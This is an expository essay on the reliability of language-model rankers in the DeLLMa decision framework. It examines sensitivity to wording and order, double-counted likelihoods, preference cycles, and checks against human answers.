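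Language models' rankings may be especially unlikely to match people's preferences when the choice involves a trade-off. *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* (2026) reports an experiment in which 25 people judged which of two characters was morally better, based on their past actions. The researchers compared these choices with scores averaged over ten language models. In five of the comparisons, one character had a strongly positive act and a mildly negative one, while the other had two mildly positive acts. On these, people's agreement with the models was not reliably different from 50%. People may have been divided on every comparison, leaving no common preference to match, or they may have sided with the models on some and against them on others, which would mean that the models had missed a common preference.

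Studies that fit a single preference function to a whole group can hide this difference. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026) compares human evaluators with GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 by fitting a function to each and averaging the squared difference between the functions. The paper notes that human evaluators tend to have their own preferences, while a single model makes all of its evaluations. A model could therefore be more consistent than the group and close to its average, but still have preferences far from those of many people in it.

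### Patience and consistency

A model's own tendencies could also affect a ranking when the goal sentence leaves something unspecified. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) cites work by Goli and Singh, who found that language models were less patient than people when choosing between earlier and later rewards. If a farmer hasn't said how long she can wait for new trees to bear fruit, a ranker with the same tendency might favour the trees that bear fruit soonest.

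The same paper cites evidence that models choose more consistently than people in gambling tasks, and Peng and colleagues list excessive rationality as one way their twins differed from people. It isn't obvious that a ranker should copy a person's inconsistencies. But most people in Tversky's experiment stood by their conflicting choices, so a ranker that removed such conflicts might override preferences its user would defend.

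More information about the user can help. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* also describes research in which clearer instructions, or examples of people's past decisions, brought models' choices closer to human ones. However, the models in the transplant study had many such examples and still did no better than a weighted sum.

### Predicting a patient's wishes

Doctors face a harder version of this problem when a patient can no longer make decisions. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes a statistical model that Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed in 2014. It would use characteristics such as age, education and religion to predict which treatment the patient would choose. Newer proposals would train a language model on the patient's own writing.

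Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that these personalised models are unnecessary if the patient's writing shows what they would want, because people can read it directly, with more context than a model would preserve. If the writing doesn't show this, the model can at best base its answer on what similar people want, though the answer will still sound personal.

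The second half of this argument applies to a ranker given only one sentence about the farmer. Where her goal leaves a preference open, the model has to fill the gap, and the digital twin results suggest it will mostly use what people in general prefer. The first half is less of a problem for DeLLMa, because even if the farmer has stated her values fully, someone still has to apply them to hundreds of imagined harvests, and a model can save her that work.

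The alternatives in medicine are also poor. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* notes that relatives and other surrogates often mispredict what patients want. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients unpredictably changed their preferences about end-of-life care. A model could therefore be worth using for an unconscious patient even if it were often wrong. The farmer's case calls for a higher standard, because she can still answer questions herself, and a few of her answers could correct a model that had assigned her the average farmer's preferences.

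## How much do the rankings depend on wording and order?

A ranking can change even when the farmer's wants stay the same if the prompt changes the wording of her goal, the description of the harvests, their order, or the other harvests in the minibatch. In recent tests on other tasks, shuffling a list reversed 15% to 21% of small models' comparisons, and stating the same odds as a chance of failure instead of success changed about a third of models' recommendations. Larger models and models that reason before they answer seem to depend less on order. Liu and colleagues did not test the four factors separately, so it is unknown how much DeLLMa's advice depends on any of them.

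### Profit, revenue and return

DeLLMa's fruit prompts specify profit, but its test scores revenue. If GPT-4's rankings reflect growing costs learned from its training data, a fruit that is expensive to grow should rank lower for profit than for revenue, and the test may then count a sound judgement as a mistake. If the rankings don't reflect costs, the two words should produce the same rankings. Liu and colleagues report results for only one of the words, so their results don't show which is the case.

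The stock problem would be a better test of wording alone. The investor's goal is described as the largest return in the paper's main illustration and as the most profit in the prompts. For someone putting $10,000 into one stock, these are the same goal, so any difference between the rankings would come from the wording.

The published tests vary the forecast, the number of sampled states and the overlap between minibatches, but not the wording, so small differences in the results are hard to interpret. GPT-4 got only two more of the 120 fruit problems right with its own forecast than with the uniform one. If replacing "profit" with a synonym could also shift the score by two or three problems, that gap would be very weak evidence that forecasting helps.

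In *Motif*, their NetHack study, Klissarov and colleagues reworded their prompt while keeping nearly the same meaning, then collected new preferences and trained new agents. The new agents did about as well as the old ones at raising the game score. When the task was to find the Oracle, agents trained with the original prompt had made their character hallucinate her, while those trained with the reworded prompt learned to go down into the dungeon and look for her. Training can turn a small change in preferences into very different behaviour, but the study tried only one rewording, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

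Rankings should change a lot when the prompt's goal changes, but hardly at all when the same goal is reworded. When Klissarov and colleagues added the sentence "Prefer agents that maximize their gold" to a basic prompt, the resulting agents collected 106% more gold.

### Paraphrases and framing

Paraphrasing alone may have a modest effect. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) had Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, compare 15 countries two at a time on six traits. It made the comparisons in five contexts, including writing a news article, a Reddit post and a school essay. The researchers then repeated all 63,000 comparisons with reworded instructions. Rewording shifted the model's preferences far less than changing the context did. So whether the farmer asks for a ranking or a magazine article about the best crop might matter more than which synonyms she uses.

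The effect also varies by model and by what the model is judging. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* infers how much models would pay for features such as a harbour view or a higher floor, using three paraphrases with the options in both orders. Llama's values were the least stable, and GPT-4o's were somewhat steadier, though in one run its value for a higher floor was close to zero.

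Stressing a different side of the same fact has a larger effect. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 240 decisions about health, money, careers and legal disputes. One version of each prompt gave the chance of success, such as 60%, and another gave the matching chance of failure, 40%. The models could recommend the action, advise against it or answer "uncertain". Their answer changed in 32.4% of cases, from 21.6% for Qwen3-VL-235B to 63.3% for GPT-4o-mini. Newer models were not always steadier, as GPT-5 changed its answer more often (33.4%) than the older GPT-4.1-mini (29.2%).

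Almost all these changes were between "uncertain" and a firm answer. The models switched directly between yes and no in only 0.63% of cases. Neither figure measures how often a ranking of harvests would change. DeLLMa's ranker can't answer "uncertain", so it has to put one harvest above the other even when it has no clear preference, and a slight change in its assessment of the risk could reverse the order.

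In a follow-up with three of the models, Zhang and colleagues found that stating the probabilities in one standard form cut the rate of changed answers from 34.2% to 6.7%. DeLLMa already does something similar, because a program describes every harvest with the same template. But the language model supplies some of the words in the template. It might describe the climate as a "mild improvement" in one forecast and "slightly less drought" in another, and these could lead to different rankings.

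Wording can affect people's ratings too. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes a survey in which 15 people rated how harmful some requests were on a scale from 1 to 100. Two of them (about 13%) gave ratings at least 15 points apart to two requests that differed only in wording.

### The order of the list

Position bias is a tendency to favour an item because of its place in the list. *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking* (Bito, Ren and He, 2026) measured its effects on film and book recommendations. Three small models, with 3 to 7 billion parameters, each ranked the same 25 candidates 20 times, with the candidates presented in a different order each time. A given order always produced the same ranking, so all the variation came from shuffling.

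They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Identical rankings have a tau of 1, and unrelated ones have a tau of about 0. The averages ranged from 0.58 to 0.70, so 15% to 21% of pairs appeared in opposite orders after two different shuffles. If a ranker were equally inconsistent with 32 harvests, reshuffling them would reverse 75 to 104 of its 496 comparisons.

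Bito and colleagues also measured how the chance of one item ranking above another depended on which parts of the list the two appeared in. For an average pair, the highest and lowest chances were 39 to 54 percentage points apart. Some of this gap is noise, because 20 shuffles provide only a few observations for each combination of parts.

Larger models appear to be steadier. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, placed the correct answer to multiple-choice questions in each of four positions and measured how much accuracy changed. The table shows the gap between the best and worst positions, in percentage points, for questions in English:

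| Model | Direct answer | Step-by-step reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 |

They describe models trained to reason at length as nearly immune to position bias. But GPT-5.2's gap rose to 20.8 points for questions in Chinese, even with step-by-step reasoning. These questions also have right answers and only four options. Order may matter more when a model has to rank 32 harvests, many of which are about equally good.

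DeLLMa's reply format did not let GPT-4 reason before ranking. The prompt also includes a sample reply that ranks the pairs in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which could encourage a model to keep the order of the list. But in the paper's sample ranking of 32 harvests, GPT-4 tended to rank later items higher. Six of its top seven came from the second half of the list, and it put the first two harvests last. This is only weak evidence, because the correlation between a later place and a higher rank is 0.27, and a random ordering would produce a correlation at least this strong, in either direction, about 13% of the time. Bito and colleagues saw the same tendency in a small Llama model, which placed items from early in the list in its top five less often.

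### The other harvests in the minibatch

The Bradley-Terry model assumes that the other harvests in the prompt don't affect which of two harvests ranks higher. A language model might break this assumption by judging each harvest relative to the others, so that a poor yield looks acceptable in a minibatch full of droughts.

The studies above provide little evidence about how the other candidates in a list affect an item's ranking. Bito and colleagues shuffled each list but kept the same candidates in it. The overlap test by Liu and colleagues also changed the number of calls, so it can't isolate the effect of the other candidates.

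DeLLMa's overlapping minibatches can't isolate the effect of order, although the model ranks each shared harvest twice. With 25% overlap, eight harvests come last in one minibatch and first in the next, where the other 24 are new. If the model orders the eight differently the second time, the cause could be their new positions or the new harvests listed with them. Matching orders don't rule out bias either, because the program shuffles the harvests only once, before dividing them up, so the eight appear in the same sequence in both prompts. A model that always ranked the earlier of two similar harvests higher would give the same order both times.

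### When the goal leaves a comparison open

Some comparisons, such as those that depend on the farmer's attitude to risk, have no right answer given the goal in the prompt. Wording and order probably affect these comparisons most, because the goal gives the model little basis for choosing.

Klissarov and colleagues let their language model answer that neither of two NetHack messages was better, and training then pushed the two messages' scores closer together. DeLLMa treats the order of tied items as a preference, even if the model broke the tie by their position in the list.

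The model could ask the farmer what she meant, but it needs a rule for deciding when her answer would matter. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proposes one. If one action is best under every reasonable reading of the request, the model should take it without asking. If each reading has a best action but no single action is best under all of them, it should ask. If no action meets the requirements, it should suggest changing them.

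Four models each attempted 4,320 tasks, such as choosing an apartment or scheduling a meeting. In half of the tasks, the model had enough information to act, and the other half required a question or a change. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra chose the right kind of response in 92.6% of tasks. Of its 321 errors, 303 were on tasks where it should have acted, an error rate of 14%, compared with less than 1% on the other tasks. Anthropic's Claude 5 Sonnet showed the same pattern, with 468 of its 551 errors on tasks where it should have acted.

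These models were good at noticing that something was missing but worse at recognising when it didn't matter. However, their prompts told them they could ask questions, which DeLLMa's ranking prompt doesn't do. The reply format also made a large difference. Li, Lin and colleagues built pairs of similar tasks in which only one needed a question or a change. Spelling out what a reply should contain raised the share of pairs for which Astra got both decisions right from 76.7% to 98.3%.

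In *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models*, Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues (2025) started with complete profiles of film viewers and deleted one preference at a time, from the most specific to the most general, then trained a small model to ask the question that would recover each deleted preference. The model learned to ask broad questions, such as which genres a viewer likes, before asking about particular directors. They report that it became much better at eliciting preferences, but another language model played the viewer.

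A questioner trained to rebuild a whole profile may ask the farmer about many things that don't affect her choice. The rule from *Ask, Relax, or Act?* suggests a shorter interview. DeLLMa could rank the harvests once for revenue and once for profit, adding typical costs to the profit prompt. It would need to ask the farmer which she meant only if the top crop changed, for example from avocados for revenue to grapes for profit. This would double the number of ranking calls and cover only the interpretations of her goal that someone had thought to include.

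### Shuffling and averaging

Shuffling the list once, as DeLLMa does, avoids systematically favouring any fruit, but chance can still place one fruit's harvests later than another's. In a list with 16 harvests of each of two fruits, the two fruits' average positions will typically differ by about three places.

Combining rankings made from different shuffles of the same items reduces the effect of chance. When Bito and colleagues combined three shuffled rankings into one, the average tau between combined rankings was 0.72 to 0.80, up from 0.58 to 0.70 for single ones. In a slower method, the model picks the best item, that item is removed, and the rest are reshuffled before the model picks again. This raised the average tau to 0.76 to 0.83, but ranking 25 items took 25 calls, which had to run one after another.

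Steadier rankings weren't necessarily more accurate. When the Llama model ranked films, the top five included a film the user went on to watch 55.6% of the time with a single ranking, 54.8% with three combined and 56.3% with the slower method. A fourth method, STELLA, corrects for the average advantage of each position. It had the best hit rate, 59.2%, and films had a similar chance of reaching the top five whatever their starting position. But pairs of its rankings of the same films had an average tau of only 0.12, so checking that every position wins equally often doesn't show that a ranker is consistent.

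DeLLMa could run each list forwards and then backwards with little extra compute. Each harvest would then have the same average position, and in any pair, each harvest would come before the other once. But harvests in the middle of the list would stay there, so this wouldn't help if the model gives too little weight to that part of the list. A third run that starts halfway through the list would move those harvests to the ends.

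Another option is to change the model itself. In *One Pass, Any Order* (2026), the same three researchers describe InvariRank, a ranker that restricts how items in a list can affect each other inside the model and gives them shared position information. Its rankings were almost identical whatever the order of the list, without any repeated calls. This method requires access to the model's internals, so people who can only send prompts to a commercial model can't use it.

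The same kind of averaging works for wording. *Mind the Gap* (2026) describes a study of models' values that put each comparison into five differently worded templates and pooled the answers. It used settings that make a model give nearly the same answer each time a prompt is repeated, which removes random variation, but rewording the prompt can still change the ranking.

Averaging can't remove an error that all the prompts share. Suppose each prompt k gives an estimate Dₖ of how far apples are ahead of peaches in expected utility:

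Dₖ = D + b + eₖ

Here D is the true lead, b is an error common to every prompt, and eₖ is an error that depends on the prompt's wording, its order and the other items being ranked. If the eₖ are independent with standard deviation σ, their mean over K prompts has standard deviation σ/√K. Averaging does not reduce b.

Averaging can even make the advice worse. Let D be 2, so that apples really are better, and let b be −3 and σ be 4. If the errors follow a bell curve, these are the chances of choosing apples:

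| Prompts averaged | Chance of choosing apples |
|---|---|
| 1 | 40% |
| 16 | 16% |
| 100 | Less than 1% |

With 100 prompts, the method almost always gives the same wrong answer. A prompt that leaves out costs could cause such an error, since every paraphrase would leave them out too.

### A small sensitivity test

Anyone who uses DeLLMa could measure these effects on their own problem. For four fruits and 16 states, there are 64 harvests. The test keeps the forecast, the sampled states and the language model fixed, and varies three things:

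| What varies | Versions |
|---|---|
| Wording | Three paraphrases of the goal and the harvest descriptions |
| Companions | Three ways of dividing the harvests into minibatches |
| Order | Each minibatch in a random order, in reverse, and starting from the middle |

Testing every combination takes 27 runs, or 81 ranking calls at three calls per run. At DeLLMa's reported cost of $0.09 to $0.37 per decision, the 27 runs would cost about $2.40 to $10.

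For each factor, the user compares runs that match on the other two and reports how often the chosen fruit changes and the average Kendall's tau between the fitted utilities. The tau comparison follows the procedure for comparing shuffled lists in *Evaluating Position Bias in Large Language Model Recommendations* (2025).

Two extra sets of runs make the results easier to interpret. Repeating one prompt unchanged shows how much the rankings vary by chance. Changing the goal, for example from profit to using as little water as possible, shows whether the ranker responds to the goal at all. If the two rankings are almost the same, the ranker is steady only because it ignores the farmer's goal.

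Tau and the advice don't always change together. In a two-fruit problem with 32 harvests, 240 of the 496 comparisons are between harvests of the same fruit. If the model puts all the harvests in a single ranking and only swaps avocado harvests with each other, tau falls but the avocado average stays the same. When two fruits are nearly tied, a few reversals can change the advice while tau stays high. The user should therefore also report how far ahead the winning fruit was in each run.

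Three paraphrases are enough to reveal a serious sensitivity to wording, but they can't rule out an occasional effect. If one wording in ten would change the chosen fruit, a test with three random wordings would miss this 73% of the time. A test with twenty random wordings, each with a single order and division, would miss it 12% of the time and need 60 calls instead of 81. If the first test suggests that wording matters more than order or companions, the twenty-wording test would be a better use of the next few dollars.

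## What errors remain when the prompt is sound?

A language model can rank harvests for the wrong reasons even when the prompt is carefully worded and the list is well shuffled. GPT-4's published explanations suggest it sometimes ranks a harvest higher because the conditions behind it are likely, and one explanation contradicts the harvest it describes. In research on other tasks, language models also give firm preferences between equally good options and only partly adopt the preferences users specify.

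### Counting likelihood twice

DeLLMa's sampling already accounts for likelihood, so a ranker that favours likely states counts likelihood twice. GPT-4 may have done this in the apple-and-grapefruit problem, where it cited a "very likely" drought. It also explained its ranking of apple and avocado harvests by writing that "we consider the most probable values of the state variables", and it used similar words for stocks. This wording may come from the prompt, which introduces the forecast as the state variables "and their most probable values".

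How much harm this does depends on how likelihood enters the ranker's judgement. Suppose the ranker adds a bonus b(s) that depends only on the state. With crossed sampling, every fruit appears in the same n states, so the average for action a becomes

(1/n) · Σₛ [U(s, a) + b(s)] = (1/n) · Σₛ U(s, a) + (1/n) · Σₛ b(s)

The last term is the same for every fruit, so it cancels when we compare them. If the ranker instead multiplies each utility by a factor w(s), the average becomes

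(1/n) · Σₛ w(s) · U(s, a)

and nothing cancels. The first farmer's utilities show the difference. A drought has a probability of 0.2 and a mild year 0.8, and the ranker favours the mild year because it is likely:

| | Avocados | Grapes | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| True utilities | 60 | 56 | Avocados, by 4 |
| 20 points added in a mild year | 76 | 72 | Avocados, by 4 |
| Utilities doubled in a mild year | 100 | 104 | Grapes, by 4 |

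Doubling changes the advice because it raises the grapes' advantage in a mild year from 10 points to 20. This has the same effect as cutting the chance of a drought from one in five to one in nine. Any factor above 1.5 would make grapes the better choice. If one fruit did better in every state, no positive factor could reverse the advice.

The additive bonus may not cancel if each fruit has its own sample of years. The avocado sample might contain 10 mild years out of 16 and the grape sample 13, so a bonus of 20 for each mild year would give grapes an extra 3.75 points on average by luck. A softmax also prevents the cancellation, because taking exponentials turns the added bonus into a multiplier.

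The bonus must also leave the fitted gaps intact, which is unlikely when the program has only a ranking. Suppose the chance of a drought is one in four, so avocados lead by 62.5 to 55. With a penalty on squared scores, the program could space four ranked harvests at 2.29, 0.71, −0.71 and −2.29, as in the peach-and-apple example. If it weights these scores by probability, avocados win by only 0.08. Now suppose the ranker adds 60 points to both mild-year harvests. Both then rank above the drought avocados, and grapes win by 0.79. The bonus would have cancelled if the program had compared the utilities themselves, but the program receives only the order, which the bonus changed.

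The bonus might also depend on the fruit. GPT-4 could favour a harvest of one fruit because that fruit's price is likely. A fruit with a more confident forecast would then receive a larger bonus on average. This would make little difference in the forecast for apples and avocados. If each step on the scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely" added one point, apples would gain an average of 8.33 points from their price and yield, and avocados 8.18.

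The explanations don't prove that GPT-4 gave any such bonus, because it wrote them after the rankings. A direct test would keep the harvests and their outcomes fixed and swap the phrases in the forecast, so that a drought became "unlikely". A consistent change in the ranking would then reveal double counting.

Some evidence from medicine suggests that probabilities in a prompt affect a model's apparent preferences as well as its beliefs. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, had four models diagnose a condition, rule it out or defer the decision. They then estimated the penalties that each model's choices implied for a missed illness, a false alarm and a deferral. When the prompt included the probability of illness, the models deferred less often, as if the penalty for deferring had increased. This happened even when the probability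 was the model's own estimate from a separate conversation.

Yamin and colleagues also tried to predict how much accurate probabilities would improve the decisions. When they held the models' apparent costs fixed, their predictions had a correlation of −0.26 with the actual improvement. Letting the costs change raised the correlation to 0.75, though this comparison favors the changed costs because they came from the same decisions. The result strengthens the case for leaving the likelihood phrases out of DeLLMa's ranking prompt, even if GPT-4 wasn't adding a simple bonus.

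### Explanations that contradict the harvest

In the avocado-and-grape problem, GPT-4 gave the top rank to an avocado harvest with a higher price and a lower yield. It began its explanation by citing "the increase in avocado yield despite the continued drought". In the next sentence, it correctly described the yield as falling, and then argued that the high price of avocados made up for this.

The mistake could affect the ranking. If each change in price or yield were 15%, ten acres of these avocados would bring in about $68,200, compared with $92,200 if their yield were rising. Grapes in the same state, with a higher price and an unchanged yield, would bring in $72,300. So avocados should not have ranked above grapes in that state, unless the changes were smaller than about 10%.

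GPT-4 made similar mistakes with stocks. When asked directly, it said AMD's share price rose from November to December 2022, then gave figures showing a fall from $69.61 to $68.09. It repeated the claim in its chain-of-thought answer. While explaining a ranking, it gave the investor's budget as $10 instead of $10,000. It also described a disaster with a "major impact" as a sign of possibly higher reward.

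Liu and colleagues present DeLLMa as a procedure that people can audit, and a user can inspect the forecast, the sampled states and the utilities. The explanations are less useful for auditing. The one that misdescribes the avocado harvest doesn't show whether GPT-4 misread the harvest before ranking it or ranked it correctly and then described it wrongly. Each explanation also covers a list of 32 items but concentrates on the top one, so it barely explains why the twelfth item ranked above the thirteenth.

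A program could catch the most obvious contradictions by having the model restate the price and yield changes for its top-ranked harvests and comparing them with the originals. Estimating each harvest's revenue in code would catch more errors, including cases where the model described a harvest correctly but valued it wrongly.

### Ranking items that nothing separates

DeLLMa requires the model to give a complete order even when it has no basis for one. The sample stock prompt includes two purchases of AMD shares. In both, AMD's growth has stalled and investors are neutral. In one, AMD is financially weak and the economy is in recession. In the other, AMD's finances and the economy are stable, but there is major political upheaval, a minor disaster and a major merger. The prompt gives little basis for deciding which purchase would earn more in a month.

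Liu and colleagues suggest that models struggle to compare volatile stocks when there is no clear right order, and may hallucinate differences. One-vs-All would ignore most of these differences, which may be why it did better than Rank2Pairs on stocks.

This is plausible, but they didn't test it. The top item could also be a guess, and One-vs-All's preference for volatile stocks could produce the same result. If each minibatch were ranked several times and the top item stayed the same while the others changed places, that would support their hypothesis.

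Even a stable order would not show that the model had a good reason for it. In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked five models to choose between pairs of numbers, common first names or invented cities. None of these choices had a right answer. Each model saw every pair in both orders and with 50 different wordings. The larger number won 70% to 79% of the time, compared with 41% to 55% in three random orderings. Names that were more popular for babies born in 2020 won 65% to 75% of the time, and names starting with a vowel won 60% to 76%.

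These preferences remained after averaging over order and wording, so the remedies for position bias would not remove them. A ranker with a slight preference for vowels might favour apples and avocados. A stated goal gives the ranker a better reason to choose, so such a preference would probably matter only when two harvests were almost equally good. We could test for this preference by giving the fruits invented names, but this would also hide anything useful the model knows about the real ones.

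The preference for larger numbers is a more immediate concern, because DeLLMa numbers the harvests in each list. GPT-4 tended to rank later items higher in the sample fruit ranking, and it did the same in the sample stock ranking, where the correlation is 0.34. If both orderings were random, their average correlation would be at least this strong, in either direction, about 2% of the time. Later items also have larger numbers, so either position or number could explain the pattern. Replacing the numbers with random codes would separate the two explanations.

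### Preferences that go in circles

A ranking can also hide cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Asking the model to compare two items at a time can reveal them. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a dataset of preferences between long answers to questions, reports violations of transitivity in 4.7% of tests for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. Random answers would produce violations at least 25% of the time.

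Occasional cycles could come from random errors around one underlying order. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tested whether such errors could fully explain the cycles. Suppose a model prefers A to B 70% of the time and B to C 60% of the time. If it has one score for each item and makes independent random errors, it should prefer A to C at least 70% of the time.

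Chawla and colleagues gave seven open models repeated comparisons of jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of atoms, with random labels for the items. If a model prefers A to B and B to C, it should also prefer A to C. In nearly every case, the models broke this rule more than random errors could explain, even when the prompt and the order were held fixed. In one moral dilemma, the model chose which of two people a runaway car should hit. GPT-OSS 20B chose to hit a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly preferred hitting the old woman to hitting the athlete.

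Chawla and colleagues propose that a model behaves as if it has several consistent orderings and uses one of them at random for each answer. A mixture of Bradley-Terry models often predicted new answers better than a single one. For the moral dilemmas, the estimated number of orderings ranged from one for Gemma 4 31B to almost five for DeepSeek-R1 14B. The higher estimates are less certain, because the method was less reliable on simulated data with five orderings. Factual questions also produced inconsistent answers. For OLMo 3 7B, the estimate was almost five orderings when the question was which city had more people.

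A ranker of harvests that behaved this way might switch criteria between minibatches. Suppose it ranks by likely revenue 60% of the time and by safety 40% of the time, choosing afresh for each call. With three minibatches, there is a 72% chance that it uses both criteria. DeLLMa would combine the resulting rankings into one set of utilities, which might suit neither a farmer who wants revenue nor one who wants safety. Consecutive minibatches share eight harvests, whose rankings could reveal the conflict, but the Bradley-Terry fit treats it as ordinary noise.

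### Preferences of the model's own

A model can rank outcomes consistently and still rank them wrongly. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) asked seven models to choose between outcomes such as saving different numbers of people from different countries, saving animals of different species, or adopting various policies. Utilities fitted to some of the choices predicted the rest with a mean accuracy of 0.944, and the lowest of the 28 results was 0.889. This does not necessarily conflict with the cycles Chawla and colleagues found, because one ordering can predict most choices and still fail on some groups of three options.

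Zhou and Ackerman then tested whether the models would work harder for outcomes they had seemed to prefer. The models wrote essays, translations, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and the prompt included a promise that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work was judged the best. Other models compared the results without seeing the promise. Work done for a preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Work done under a direct instruction to make a strong effort won 76.8% of the time, so the judges could detect better work.

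Zhou and Ackerman conclude that such preferences should not be taken as evidence of goals that motivate a model. They did not test the most advanced models, and they note that other situations might produce different results. But even if these preferences don't motivate the model, they could still affect its rankings, because DeLLMa asks the model to choose between outcomes, the same task in which the preferences appeared.

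Preferences also seem to carry over better between some tasks than others. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) examines three games in which players balance their own gains against those of others and the environment. Preferences estimated from 15 standard tests did not consistently predict how the models played, but a description fitted to one game helped predict choices in the others. A general test of a model's values may therefore reveal little about how it would rank harvests.

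Instructions can change these preferences, but not precisely. Abels and colleagues gave models 24 personas, such as someone concerned about the environment. The models' choices broadly reflected the intended priorities, but the weight they gave each priority varied between models and games.

Yamin and colleagues gave more exact instructions that said how heavily to weigh a missed illness, a false alarm and a deferral. The models' decisions usually moved towards these weights, but often by too little or too much. For GPT-5, the weights implied by its decisions moved in the wrong direction in 12.5% of cases with a high level of reasoning and 25% with a minimal level. The farmer's goal sentence is much less exact, which leaves more room for the ranker's own priorities to affect the ranking.

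Asking the model what it values is not a reliable check either. The general costs that models reported matched their decisions in 24% to 58% of cases, while costs estimated from their decisions matched in 61% to 82%. At 24%, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning did worse than a random choice among the three possible decisions, which would match a third of the time.

### Why a good fit can mislead

Held-out accuracy measures how well a utility function predicts the ranker's answers, not whether those answers suit the farmer. For example, if the ranker always preferred the fruit with the longer name, its answers would be perfectly predictable but useless to her.

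We can work out how much a good fit contributes. Let h be the share of comparisons on which the fitted utilities predict the ranker correctly, and let q be the share on which the ranker agrees with the farmer. The share on which the utilities agree with the farmer must then lie between

h + q − 1 and 1 − |h − q|

If h is the 94.4% accuracy from Zhou and Ackerman and q is GPT-4's 68.4% agreement with DeLLMa's annotators, the utilities would agree with the farmer on between 62.8% and 74.0% of comparisons. This is only an illustration, because the two figures come from different models and tasks. If the fit were perfect, the utilities would reproduce all of the ranker's mistakes and agree with the farmer on exactly 68.4% of comparisons.

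## How can the ranker be checked against people?

A language model ranks harvests so that the farmer doesn't have to, but only her own comparisons can show whether the rankings match her preferences. Checking every pair would save her no work, so a check has to rely on a small sample of human answers. Other people's answers are an imperfect substitute for hers, because people disagree with each other.

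### Whose answers count?

The best judge depends on which part of the ranking is in doubt. An experienced grower can judge as well as the farmer whether a higher price makes up for a smaller avocado crop, since that is a question of fact. But only the farmer can say whether a larger income makes up for heavy water use, because the answer depends on her values. A crowd of strangers is the right judge when the decision is for the public, as with the heart transplants, or when researchers want to know how well people in general can apply a written goal.

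Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) say in *AltRA-Test* that their method for testing model judges cannot detect errors that the model shares with its human annotators. Annotators who see only the prompt can miss the same things as the model, such as the growing costs that the fruit prompt leaves out. A grower who knows what avocados cost to produce could notice the omission.

The farmer should answer before she sees the model's ranking, so it doesn't influence her, and she should answer some questions twice. If she changes her answer to one in ten of the repeated questions and her mistakes are independent, even a perfect ranker would match only about 95% of her answers.

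### Which pairs to ask about

Most pairs of harvests matter little to her decision. With avocados, grapes and 16 states, there are 32 harvests and 496 pairs. Only 16 of these pairs compare avocados with grapes in the same state. With crossed sampling, the differences within these 16 pairs are enough to decide between the fruits, but a random sample of 50 pairs would probably include only one or two of them.

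The farmer could answer a random sample to estimate overall agreement, then go through all 16 same-state pairs. For each pair, she would say which fruit she would rather have planted and how much it would matter to her.

A program could also favour pairs where reversing the ranking would change the advice, as long as every pair has some chance of being chosen. To estimate overall agreement, it would then weight each answer by one over the probability of choosing that pair.

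### When she can't decide

The farmer will be uncertain about some pairs. The analyst should report the agreement rate both with and without her "uncertain" answers, as Zilberstein and colleagues did in their transplant study. These answers also help test the ranker. If its utilities suit the farmer, the two utilities in a pair should usually be closer together when she finds the pair hard to judge.

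The ranker should also be able to give a neutral answer. In *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) gave five models questions on which people disagree, such as whether a large social circle is better than a few close friends. The models were fairly neutral when they answered directly, but much more likely to take a side when they judged written arguments for each position. In early trials, GPT-4o often picked a side unless the prompt explicitly offered a neutral answer.

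After DeLLMa's ranking, a follow-up prompt could ask the model to judge the farmer's pairs and let it answer "uncertain", although judging two harvests is a different task from ranking 32.

### How many answers are enough?

If the answers are independent, the margin of error on an agreement rate p from n answers is

margin = 1.96 · √(p(1 − p) / n)

With 412 independent answers, the margin of error on GPT-4's 68.4% agreement with DeLLMa's annotators is 4.5 points, as mentioned earlier. With 40 answers, about as many as each participant gave in the transplant study, it would be 14 points. Reducing it to 3 points would take about 920 answers.

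The answers are not independent if several people judged the same pairs. When GPT-4 ranks a pair wrongly, most of those people will disagree with it together. If m people judge each pair, the margin grows by a factor of

√(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between two people's agreement with GPT-4 on the same pair. If each annotator is right on 79% of pairs and GPT-4 on 82%, as the study's averages suggest, ρ is about 0.24. With four people per pair, the 412 answers would cover only 103 pairs and be worth about 240 independent answers. The margin would then be 5.9 points.

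Answers from the same person are related too. Someone who pays little attention to yields will repeatedly disagree with the model in the same way. With only a few annotators, even thousands of answers would be much stronger evidence about those people than about people in general.

### Equal agreement, different advice

Two rankers can agree with the farmer equally often and still recommend different fruits. The first farmer's utilities were 100 for avocados and 40 for grapes in a drought, and 50 for avocados and 60 for grapes in a mild year. With a one-in-four chance of drought, avocados have the higher expected utility, 62.5 compared with 55 for grapes.

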